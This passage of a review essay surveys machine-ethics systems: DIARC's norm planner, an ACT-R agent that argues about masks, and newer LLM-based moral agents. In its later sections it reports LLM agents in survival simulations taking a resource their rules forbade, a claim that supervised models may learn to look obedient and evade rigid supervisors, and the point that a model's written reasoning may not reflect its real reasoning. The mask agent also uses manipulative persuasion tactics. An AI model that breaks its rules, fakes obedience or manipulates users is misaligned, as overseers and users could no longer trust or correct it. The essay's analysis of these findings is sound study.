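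Scheutz now argues in Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024) that "value alignment" should be called "norm alignment", because machines don't have values. If he opened an umbrella during a meeting, he would break a social norm without violating anyone's values.

### From forbidden actions to forbidden plans

DIARC consists of separate programs for tasks such as understanding speech, seeing and moving. Each program registers the actions it makes possible, and programs can join or leave while the robot is running. A goal manager receives goals from people or from the robot itself, ranks them and selects actions. Designers can therefore add moral checks in one place, the goal manager, although the information for those checks comes from many programs.

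Scheutz and Malle began by giving DIARC a list of impermissible actions. If the robot was about to perform one, it would look for a permissible alternative. If it found none, it could use a moral reasoner to judge whether refusing would be worse than acting. Unless the reasoner overrode the prohibition, the action would fail. The painkiller case depends on that override, but they don't specify how the moral reasoner would decide.

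According to *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures* (Jackson, Li and colleagues, 2021), DIARC's moral checks before 2021 could only ban an action in every context or in none, and they covered only the immediate consequences of the next action. A robot could therefore start a task and find halfway through that it had to refuse the rest.

Jackson and colleagues, at the Colorado School of Mines, connected DIARC to a planner that deals with both problems. They write a norm as

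*C* ⇒ forbidden(*x*)

which means that the robot must not do *x* in context *C*. The planner turns this into a constraint on every step *k* of a plan:

not (*C* at step *k* and *x* at step *k*)

An obligation works the same way, except that the constraint rules out *C* without *x*. The planner then searches for a series of actions that reaches the goal and satisfies every constraint. If there isn't one, it returns a minimal set of goals, norms and action requirements that conflict. The robot could use this set to explain why it refuses.

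The context comes from LiDAR, a sensor that uses laser light to measure distances in every direction. A recognition program divides the measurements into small blocks of space. It has learned which blocks and features best identify a place, and sends a label such as "corridor" to the goal manager.

### An order to report occupants

Jackson and colleagues tested the system on a Clearpath Husky, a mobile robot without arms, in four kinds of place in a university building: a corridor, a laboratory, a study room and a washroom. In each, the robot received the command "report occupants". To obey, it had to make a noise to get people's attention, take a picture and report who was there. The only norm in the scenario banned taking pictures in the washroom.

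The planner returned the three-step plan everywhere except the washroom, where it flagged taking a picture as incompatible with being there. Jackson and colleagues judged the system by whether the planner gave these expected results and did not ask anyone to rate its behaviour, so the system counts as *built*.

Jackson and colleagues recorded the LiDAR data beforehand and played it back to avoid gathering students during the pandemic. The robot carried out none of the plans and did not turn the conflict into a spoken refusal, so it never refused anyone. The scenario contains no distancing rule, although Hajdas's review describes a robot that enforces COVID-19 distancing.

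The test still goes beyond a pure simulation because the system had to identify each place from real sensor data, whereas CareBot received simplified sights and sounds from its simulated world. The washroom case also shows why a robot should plan ahead. The norm doesn't forbid making a noise, so a robot that checked one action at a time could startle people in the washroom before discovering that it wasn't allowed to take the picture.

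The norm doesn't fully protect privacy because it depends on where the robot is, not on what its camera can see. The robot could stand in the corridor and photograph people through an open washroom door. A robot that could include moving in its plan might also leave the washroom, photograph the corridor and report the people there, unless the goal specified which room to report on. Programmers could easily close both loopholes if they thought of them.

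Like the other designs, this one depends on correct perception, but Jackson and colleagues do not report how often the recognition program made mistakes in this test. That program is the only part that learned from data, so the system is a hybrid only in the engineer's sense.

### What a refusal communicates

Jackson's doctoral dissertation, *Agency and Influence* (2022), describes the same washroom test and still leaves the spoken refusal to future work. His other experiments show that a robot's careless requests for clarification about a bad command can weaken people's own application of moral norms. If someone tells a robot to break a window and it asks, "Which one?", the question implies that it is willing to break one.

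He developed an algorithm within DIARC to prevent this and evaluated it by having people rate videos of a robot responding to a human. This tests a moral component of DIARC with users, though watching a robot on video is different from being refused by one. He also found that a refusal's politeness should match the severity of the violation.

Another DIARC paper, *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* by Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, describes how a robot can determine whether a person is authorised to give an instruction, and whether the robot can and should follow it. When it refuses, it should give its reasons. A complete version of the washroom robot would need to combine these abilities with the planner and Jackson's findings about wording.

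### An agent that argues about masks

*A Storytelling Robot Managing Persuasive and Ethical Stances via ACT-R* (Augello, Città and colleagues, 2021) describes the ACT-R system, a conversational agent designed for a physical robot. Because pandemic restrictions kept visitors out of the laboratory, participants instead talked online with a simulated robot, which asked what they knew about COVID-19 and whether they intended to wear masks and get vaccinated.

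The agent's unmet needs drive the conversation. It begins with a need to socialise, so it introduces itself. It then needs to find out what the user knows and intends. If the user doesn't intend to follow a rule, the agent develops a need to argue and looks for something persuasive to say.

ACT-R retrieves knowledge for each step according to its activation:

*A*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ + Σⱼ *W*ⱼ*S*ⱼᵢ + *e*

*B*ᵢ is higher for an item that the agent has used often or recently. Each element *j* of the current goal adds activation according to its weight, *W*ⱼ, and the strength of its association with the item, *S*ⱼᵢ. The last term, *e*, is random noise.

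In an invented example, a user has just said that she won't wear a mask, and the goal contains "mask" and "unwilling", each with a weight of 0.5.

| Item in memory | Base level | From "mask" | From "unwilling" | Activation before noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for masks | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2.0 | 0.5 × 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Advice on washing hands | 1.2 | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.5 × 1.0 | 1.9 |

The agent used the advice about hands more recently, but the argument for masks fits the conversation better, so the agent selects it unless noise reverses their ranking. Augello and colleagues chose ACT-R partly because this flexibility lets the dialogue depart from a fixed sequence. They used ACT-R as a framework for building the agent and did not try to reproduce human performance.

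The agent's ethics come from Aristotle and from a modern theory about the virtues of a good arguer. Augello and colleagues chose open-mindedness, which includes listening carefully and taking other people's views seriously. This virtue affects one part of the conversation, in which the agent asks the user to imagine being allergic to the material in masks. The open-minded version then suggests keeping a distance and washing hands often, while the other offers no alternative.

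The agent is only modestly open-minded. It brings up the allergy itself with a response ready, and no objection from a user can change its position on masks. It also argues in ways that an honest arguer might avoid. With unwilling users, it chooses at random among stressing what they could lose, citing an authority from an unrelated field and appealing to what most people think. Augello and colleagues chose these techniques because they expected them to work through quick, automatic thinking, and they acknowledge that the agent can't tell when it is legitimate to use them.

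### What the ratings measure

Augello and colleagues recruited participants through Facebook groups and WhatsApp. The program randomly determined whether each participant would use the open-minded version. This is a strength of the study because differences between participants were unlikely to favour one version systematically.

Participants rated their interaction with the agent 8.79 out of 10 on average. They gave 7.65 to the idea that such a system could raise awareness of important issues, and 6.57 to the idea that a physical robot would do better. They were also asked whether imagining the allergy had helped them re-evaluate their views. Those who met the open-minded agent averaged more than 7.5 on this question, higher than the other group.

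Augello and colleagues take this difference as evidence that storytelling persuades people when the agent is open-minded. But only four participants had disagreed with wearing masks. For most of the others, re-evaluating their views might have meant becoming more sympathetic to people who don't wear masks, which could be a good outcome but isn't persuasion to follow the rule.

The open-minded agent also gave practical advice that the other agent didn't, so participants may have responded to the advice rather than to any impression of virtue. Participants answered a question about whether the agent had seemed willing to consider their needs, which is closer to open-mindedness, but Augello and colleagues don't compare the two versions on it. A third version that gave equally useful advice unrelated to the allergy would help separate the two explanations.

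The results for the persuasive techniques are much weaker. Only the four users who disagreed with masks and the seven who disagreed with vaccination heard these arguments. Stressing losses and citing an authority seemed to increase agreement, while appealing to the majority seemed to reduce it. With so few people divided among three techniques, one or two unusual answers could have produced any of these results.

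The agent counts as *tested* because users judged it. Their ratings are evidence that people found the conversation satisfactory and may have valued the alternative it offered. Augello and colleagues did not compare the agent with a simpler program that delivered the same lines, so the ratings do not show that ACT-R was necessary.

### Norms that nobody has stated

Neither system had to recognise an unfamiliar norm. People gave the washroom robot its norm and its list of places in advance. If it entered a changing room, it would have no label for the place and no rule against taking a picture there. The planner can accept new norms from other parts of DIARC, but something has to supply them.

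Newer agents also have difficulty following unstated norms. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark that does not use DIARC, gave agents everyday tasks without mentioning a relevant social norm. In 779 of 1,650 trials without a hint, the agent reached its goal but broke the norm. When washing used dishes, agents achieved the goal 64.7% of the time but never complied with the norm. A specific hint raised compliance to 42.7% on that task and to 63.8% across all tasks.

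Jackson and colleagues' planner has the opposite strengths. It never returns a plan that breaks a norm it has received, provided its information about the situation is correct, but it can't infer a missing norm. An agent might therefore do better if a learned component proposed norms and a planner enforced them. The agent would still need a way to reject bad proposals, because the planner would enforce those just as strictly.

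*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026), from Scheutz's laboratory, introduces SNIC, a set of test cases that people have checked. SNIC measures whether a language model can use a norm to work out which object a speaker means. For example, someone who asks for "the cup" probably wants the clean one, not a stranger's half-finished coffee. A robot with this ability could interpret more requests correctly, but SNIC evaluates language models, not a complete DIARC robot.

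Neither system learned moral reactions from experience or interacted with the same people for long. Over several months, a robot's users might discover how to word orders so that no norm applies, or start ignoring refusals they had heard many times. Augello and colleagues questioned participants only at the end of one conversation, so they could not tell whether anyone who reconsidered their views later behaved differently.

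## Why the approach stalled

In his 2025 review, Hajdas found nine working programs that used a cognitive architecture for moral reasoning, each built on a different architecture. Most followed fixed ethical rules that programmers had written, and there was no shared benchmark. Six of the nine were artificial moral agents, and only one of those, the conversational agent that discussed masks, had a dedicated evaluation. Hajdas judges cognitive architectures "conditionally suitable" for modelling moral reasoning, but he calls the results so far "rather unimpressive" and says that many of the programs do no better than existing ones that use no cognitive architecture.

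Hajdas wrote the review alone in ten weeks as a bachelor's thesis. He searched for the phrase "cognitive architecture" and for only three architectures by name: ACT-R, Soar and LIDA. His rule was to exclude programs that used neural networks, but he included MONE, which is a neural model, and CLARION, which is partly neural. He did not check the original researchers' claims. He also counted their attitudes towards their own work as evidence of suitability, although people tend to be optimistic about something they have just built.

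These limits affect Hajdas's best-known finding. His nine studies do not include the ICARUS work, MoralDM or the tram model by Highstead and colleagues. The tram model and the mask agent both ran on ACT-R, so a fuller list would contain at least one repeated architecture. But the two programs have little in common beyond ACT-R itself, so Hajdas is still right that groups seldom built on each other's moral components.

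Other reviews are more hopeful, partly because they consider what architectures could do. Cervantes, López and Cervantes (2020), in *Toward ethical cognitive architectures for the development of artificial moral agents*, describe agents inspired by biological minds as among the most challenging to create. Bickley and Torgler (2023), in *Cognitive architectures for artificial intelligence ethics*, recommend architectures because future AI will face dilemmas that its creators did not foresee and that nobody can hard-code answers for. However, Hajdas found mostly hard-coded answers when he examined the programs.

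### A field that never grew

Hajdas's nine studies appeared between 2013 and 2024, fewer than one a year. Because the rate was never high, asking why the approach didn't grow is more useful than asking why researchers abandoned it.

Language models can't have caused the original slowdown, because eight of the nine studies appeared before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The LIDA group's last publication on moral agents dates from 2015. In 2017, Scheutz wrote in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* that very few researchers in the cognitive systems community were working on moral reasoning, and that no cognitive architecture had even rudimentary moral competence. Earlier successes of neural networks may have drawn students and money away, but the reviews don't measure this. Language models could more plausibly explain why the field has stayed small since 2022.

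The approach initially benefited from a trend in AI research. Wallach and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the field was returning to systems with more general intelligence, after a long period of building programs for narrow tasks such as chess. General intelligence did become a central aim of AI, but most of the effort went into learned models.

### Which obstacles were real

The work in Memphis stalled largely because LIDA was unfinished. The software did not implement feelings or volitional decision-making, so nobody could run the moral design. But Soar and ACT-R had been running for decades, and the moral programs on them were no more ambitious than CareBot. More programmers could also have finished LIDA, but Franklin's group was small, and he had retired before CareBot appeared.

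Writing knowledge by hand was laborious for every project. Even MoralDM's large store of everyday facts did not include the fact that people might treat land as sacred. Hajdas adds that architectures are hard to learn and to connect to other software. He suggests that this is why many researchers settled for forbidding certain actions, which is easier to program than richer moral reasoning.

Hand-coding might also have a limit that no amount of work could overcome. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (Kim and Ahn, 2026) draws on the argument that no closed set of exception-free principles can contain all moral knowledge. If that is right, programmers could never finish writing down ethics, although they might finish the rules for a domain as narrow as a medicine cabinet. This is a serious objection to a purely top-down agent, but a weaker one to the hybrid proposal,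 in which learned reactions were supposed to cover what the rules left out. The builders mostly omitted the learning, though nothing in principle stopped them from including it.

Perception was a different kind of obstacle, because it reflected the limits of the technology of the time rather than of the approach. In 2010, Wallach and colleagues listed vision, speech and the understanding of meaning among the abilities that technology had not yet achieved. A robot that couldn't recognise bullying, for example, had no way to object to it. A laboratory that specialised in moral reasoning could not have solved these problems with more effort.

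Poor perception can explain why there were no moral robots in hospitals, but not why simulated ones did so little. In simulation, programmers can supply the morally relevant facts directly. CareBot and the food robot both got their facts this way, but still made only a few simple choices.

The limited reuse and divided aims resulted from researchers' choices. In all nine studies, the researchers began with a behaviour or question and then picked an architecture for it. Nobody set out to run the same moral task on two architectures, so later researchers had no evidence for preferring one. The division between modelling people and building good agents also made results harder to compare. But the two kinds of work have similar technical needs, and the researchers could have shared tools and test cases without agreeing on what counts as success.

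A simpler explanation is that other researchers had little reason to copy the programs. The food robot, for example, did nothing that required Soar. To make a case for the architecture, someone would have had to show that it could handle a new moral problem with less extra work than a purpose-built program would need. The approach's main selling point was the work saved by using one mechanism for everything, and the published programs were too small to demonstrate that saving.

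### What language models changed

Bickley and Torgler quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote in 2019 that trustworthy moral reasoning requires general common sense and that even the best AI systems lacked it. Language models have since supplied much of this common-sense knowledge, which they learn from enormous amounts of text, so nobody has to enter facts such as people's dislike of strangers reading their letters.

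Researchers can also train models directly on moral judgments. The Delphi system learned from 1.7 million annotations of everyday situations, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). MoralDM's memory contained at most about a dozen solved dilemmas. The same paper classifies ways of teaching values to language models as top-down, bottom-up or hybrid, so these older terms are still in use. In the hybrid methods, general principles and learned social norms correct each other.

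Models that accept images may help with perception too. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) proposes using them in robots to identify which norms apply to a scene and whether someone has broken one. Programmers would then not have to write a rule for every social situation. For example, a robot entering a changing room for the first time might work out that it shouldn't take a picture.

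An agent can have moral knowledge and fail to act on it. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put 11 language models in simulated survival scenarios. Each agent could share resources, cooperate, or draw on a supply that humans critically needed and the rules explicitly put off limits. Some models behaved ethically, some exploited the supply, and others changed their behavior with the circumstances. Many behaved less ethically as resources became scarce.

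Mohammadi and Yavari responded by adding a system that represents guilt and satisfaction and feeds them back to the agent. This resembles LIDA's use of feelings and addresses a similar problem. Language models have since supplied the broad knowledge that the old architectures most lacked. The architectures were designed to get an agent to apply such knowledge at the right moment, against a competing goal.

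### Language models that write the rules

One way to combine the two technologies is to have a language model supply the knowledge for an existing architecture. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to turn ordinary language into rules for Soar. *NL2CA* (2025) starts with written accounts of how people made decisions. A language model translates these into temporal logic, which can express statements such as "whenever the patient is asleep, wait", and a second component evaluates the translation. The result is a set of if-then rules that an agent can follow. In earlier projects, researchers usually asked the language model directly what an agent should do. The written accounts are meant to make *NL2CA*'s rules closer to what people do.

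This could make hand-coding much less work. A hospital could supply nurses' accounts of difficult shifts and get a first draft of a care robot's rules within hours. But the accounts would also include the nurses' bad habits. If nurses on a busy ward often ignored a patient who called repeatedly, an accurate translation could still produce a cruel rule, so someone would have to review the rules one by one.

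*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) gives the language model a wider role in a robot that runs on Soar. The language model translates people's requests into symbols, provides common-sense knowledge, and turns the agent's symbols back into speech. Soar maintains the plans and the world model, and makes the final decision. By publication, the researchers had done little work on connecting the language model to this agent, so the paper mostly describes a proposed design.

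Ron Sun, who developed CLARION, discusses combining cognitive architectures with language models in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024). CLARION has four subsystems, for action, reasoning, motivation and self-regulation, and each uses explicit rules alongside neural networks. A language model would fit fairly naturally on the neural side, where it could supply quick responses for the rules to check. But it would not provide the motivational subsystem, which Bretz and Sun's moral model depended on.

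### Workspaces made of language models

Other researchers build the architecture out of language models. *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (Shang, 2026) presents Global Workspace Agents, in which several models with different roles share one workspace. In each cycle, an attention agent retrieves relevant memories, and a generator proposes several thoughts. A critic scores each thought from −5 to +5, and a meta agent picks one and decides whether to answer or think again. The generator and critic resemble LIDA's proposers and objectors, but LIDA has no separate judge like the meta agent, which can overrule the critic's scores.

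Shang's design also has a way out of repetitive deliberation. It measures how varied the recent thoughts have been, as an entropy *H*, and sets the generator's randomness to

*T* = *T*₀ + α*e*^(−β*H*)

where *T*₀ is the normal level and α and β are settings. When the agent keeps returning to the same idea, *H* falls and *T* rises, so the generator tries something different. This should help with a puzzle. In a moral case, the repeated idea could be a sound objection, and the extra randomness might then produce an excuse.

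This design handles ethics through a fixed text called the "core self", which the system inserts at the start of every cycle. The text is meant to state the agent's ethical boundaries, though Shang's example mainly describes a curious, honest personality. The boundaries at least don't fade from memory, as a LIDA agent's rules can.

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, which compares ten older architectures with about fifty modern systems, finds that the main part of LIDA still missing from its modern counterparts is the ability to learn from outcomes what deserves attention. Some modern systems have a workspace where content competes to be broadcast, and others learn which agents to include in a team, but none in the sample combines the broadcast with learning which content to admit. A LIDA agent would need that combination to become more sensitive to other people's pain. The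 ratings are provisional and come from a single coder. The review also finds that modern designers often arrived independently at mechanisms like those in the older architectures.

Work on fast and slow reasoning relates similarly to the older designs. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that fast models may skip important steps, that slow ones can reason for too long, and that newer methods try to combine the two. Fast and slow models differ in how much they reason. A hybrid moral agent needs to control that amount, but its reactions and rules must also be able to conflict.

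### Two systems for moral conflict

Kim and Ahn's system, CREA, deals with moral questions directly. It starts with an intuitive judgment, looks for principles that conflict with it, and revises the judgment until the system can justify it. Language models with different roles carry out this process in 20 steps. Five models supply principles and counterarguments, and the system stores its earlier reasoning for reuse.

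Kim and Ahn compared four versions, from a single agent to the full system, and ran each 500 times. The versions that spread the reasoning over several models got higher scores for justification and for agreement with ethical norms. However, CREA's own language models gave those scores, and no ethicist judged the advice. A group of models might simply give higher scores to the kind of answer that a group of models writes. Kim and Ahn say that the results compare designs and don't establish that the advice is morally right. CREA also only gives advice. A person makes the final decision, so CREA never has to act on its revised judgment while a patient waits.

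Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, concentrate on the moment when two legitimate values conflict. Their example is a doctor's answer that could be blunt or gently phrased, with both versions true. The system should first check whether better information would remove the conflict. If it would, engineers should fix the measurement. If the conflict is truly moral, the system gives each option a score

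score(*a*) = Σ *c*(*t*) × *W*(*t*, *a*)

where *c*(*t*) is its confidence in moral theory *t*, and *W*(*t*, *a*) is how good that theory considers option *a*.

As an invented example, suppose a theory that stresses honesty scores the blunt answer 1 and the gentle answer 0.8, while a theory that stresses kindness scores the blunt answer 0 and the gentle answer 1. If the system has 90% confidence in the honesty theory, the blunt answer scores higher, 0.9 to 0.82. At 70%, the gentle answer scores higher, 0.86 to 0.7. Whoever sets the confidence levels therefore decides how patients hear bad news, but anyone can see the setting and argue about it.

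Hughes and Nguyen connect this procedure to global workspace theory because a system has to represent both values together before it can choose between them. They offer a small benchmark with five kinds of conflict. Its expected answers come from their own framework, so a high score would mean a system follows the framework. They leave comparison with people's moral judgments to future work.

### Are architectures easier to inspect?

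Bickley and Torgler's main argument for cognitive architectures is transparency. When AI makes a harmful choice, people need to know how it reached that choice so that they can correct it. An architecture has separate parts for setting goals, planning and acting, so an investigator could in principle find the part that failed and decide who was responsible. Hajdas also lists transparency among the strengths of the existing programs.

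Those programs were very small, though. Anyone can follow an agent that counts people on two tracks, whether or not it uses ACT-R. A LIDA agent with thousands of learned associations would be much harder to follow. The existing programs are therefore poor evidence that a large architecture would stay readable.

A labelled part may also do something other than what its label suggests. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, trained small language models whose modules could communicate only through a workspace. One module had information about who was holding each object and another about where each person was, so the model needed both to answer "Where is the football?"

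A correct answer doesn't show how the modules divided the work. The answering module might receive the holder's name and look up that person's location, or it might receive the finished answer and pass it on. To separate these possibilities, He and Wu swapped in a message from a different story. In the original story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. After the swap, a module that ignores the message will output "room", one that passes on a finished answer will output "kitchen", and one that combines the message with its own memory will output "hospital".

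In He and Wu's four main models, the swap produced the third answer 97% of the time, so the modules were combining information. But another model with a workspace hardly used its broadcast. Two others with a workspace differed only in their training data, yet one combined information while the other passed on finished answers. They were equally accurate, and cutting the connection affected them equally, so an investigator who relied on the architecture diagram would have been wrong about one of them.

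The same test would be useful for moral agents. If one module supplies a rule and another makes the decision, an investigator could swap in a different rule and see whether the decision changes as it should. Without such a test, a record of a rule appearing just before a good decision might show only that the two occurred together. He and Wu's questions are far simpler than a moral dilemma, and it would be harder to design swaps with distinct predictions when the only possible answers are yes and no.

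Language models make the demand for transparency more pressing. Kim and Ahn point out that a person who gets moral advice from a model usually can't see the reasoning behind it, and that a model can give different judgments, with different reasons, when presented with the same dilemma twice. The reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its answer.

This strengthens the case for systems that have to record their decisions in a fixed form. Hughes and Nguyen want a system to choose its rule before it writes any explanation, and to log which values conflicted and which one it sacrificed. Such a log doesn't depend on whether a model writes out its reasoning. But if a language model estimates how kind each answer is, the log will contain the estimate but not how the model reached it. A workspace made of language models has the same weakness. Investigators can read every message in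 Shang's design, but a critic that doesn't write out most of its reasoning could still produce a plausible objection that had little to do with its score.

An older architecture that keeps the decision in Soar avoids part of this problem, because investigators can see which rules led to the choice. They would still have to trust the language model's translation of the situation into symbols. If it described a frightened patient as "calm", Soar could apply its rules correctly and still choose the wrong action.

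*Black Box Deployed* (2025) objects to any use of symbolic rules to govern a language model. Under such supervision, the model may learn to look obedient, and a much more capable model could find ways around a rigid supervisor. This is a good reason not to rely on rules for open-ended conduct, but it is less convincing for a narrow physical limit. A lock can keep a robot out of a medicine cabinet however intelligent the robot is, provided that it can't open the lock or persuade someone else to.

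Transparency is also valuable only if someone can act on it. *Minimum levels of interpretability for artificial moral agents* defines an agent's autonomy by how much a person can change its decisions by interacting with it. A nurse who could read a robot's plan and stop it would prevent a fatal injection, whereas a perfect record of the injection would only help investigators prevent the next one.

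### Work that continued

Some groups never stopped working on the approach. Forbus, who worked on MoralDM in 2008, is still publishing on moral and social norms. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) presents SocialBot, an agent that runs on the Companion architecture. SocialBot remembers what people like, and answers questions about them only if they would permit it. Its language system builds on work published in 2009 by Forbus and Tomai, another of MoralDM's designers. Hajdas found this kind of long-term reuse missing between groups.

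SocialBot has to handle people changing their minds. It treats sharing as forbidden unless the person has allowed it. When two statements conflict, it chooses between them based on how broad each one is and, in some cases, which came later.

| Earlier statement | Later statement | What the agent concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Don't share my medical records | You may tell my husband my prescriptions | It may tell him the prescriptions and nothing else |
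| You must tell my children about my health conditions | Don't share my medical records | It may tell no one |
| You may share my medical records | Don't tell my husband my prescriptions | It may share everything except his wife's prescriptions with him |
| Don't tell Socrates which drinks I like | You may share what I think of juice | It may tell others about juice, but not Socrates |

In the last two cases, the order makes no difference. A permission can make an exception to an earlier ban that covers it completely, but when a ban and a permission only partly overlap, the ban applies. This is cautious, and sometimes too cautious, since the person who mentioned juice may have meant to include Socrates.

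Olson and colleagues proved that the rules never make the same act both permissible and impermissible. They then tested SocialBot on 1,536 artificial dialogues that covered every type of conflict, and it answered all of them correctly. The dialogues used simple sentences about one kind of action, so the test mainly confirms that the program follows its own logic. SocialBot can't weigh one person's wishes against another's. It also treats "you must tell my children" only as permission, so it would never contact them on its own.

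SocialBot can learn a new norm from a sentence, which the washroom robot could not do, and the norm takes effect immediately. But it still has no learned moral reactions, so it isn't a hybrid agent in Wallach and Allen's sense.

Other researchers have continued to pursue hybrid agents without a general cognitive architecture. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that learns from rewards, with a separate component that uses arguments from different stakeholders to determine which norms apply. The design converts that component's conclusions into rewards for training. The agent can therefore learn to follow them by habit, as LIDA was supposed to do through repeated deliberation.

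*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) introduces GRACE, which divides the work more strictly. A symbolic moral module decides which types of action are permissible, and another module chooses the most effective action of those types. When the agent misbehaves, a human overseer or expert committee says what it should have done and why, and the moral module uses that reason to update its rules. The agent can thus keep learning about ethics, and people can read what it has learned.

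The "normatively monolithic agency" in that title is close to what Wallach and colleagues had recommended, which was one set of mechanisms for both moral and non-moral decisions. GRACE's designers want the learning and the explicit reasons that the hybrid proposal called for, but they put moral reasoning in a separate module.
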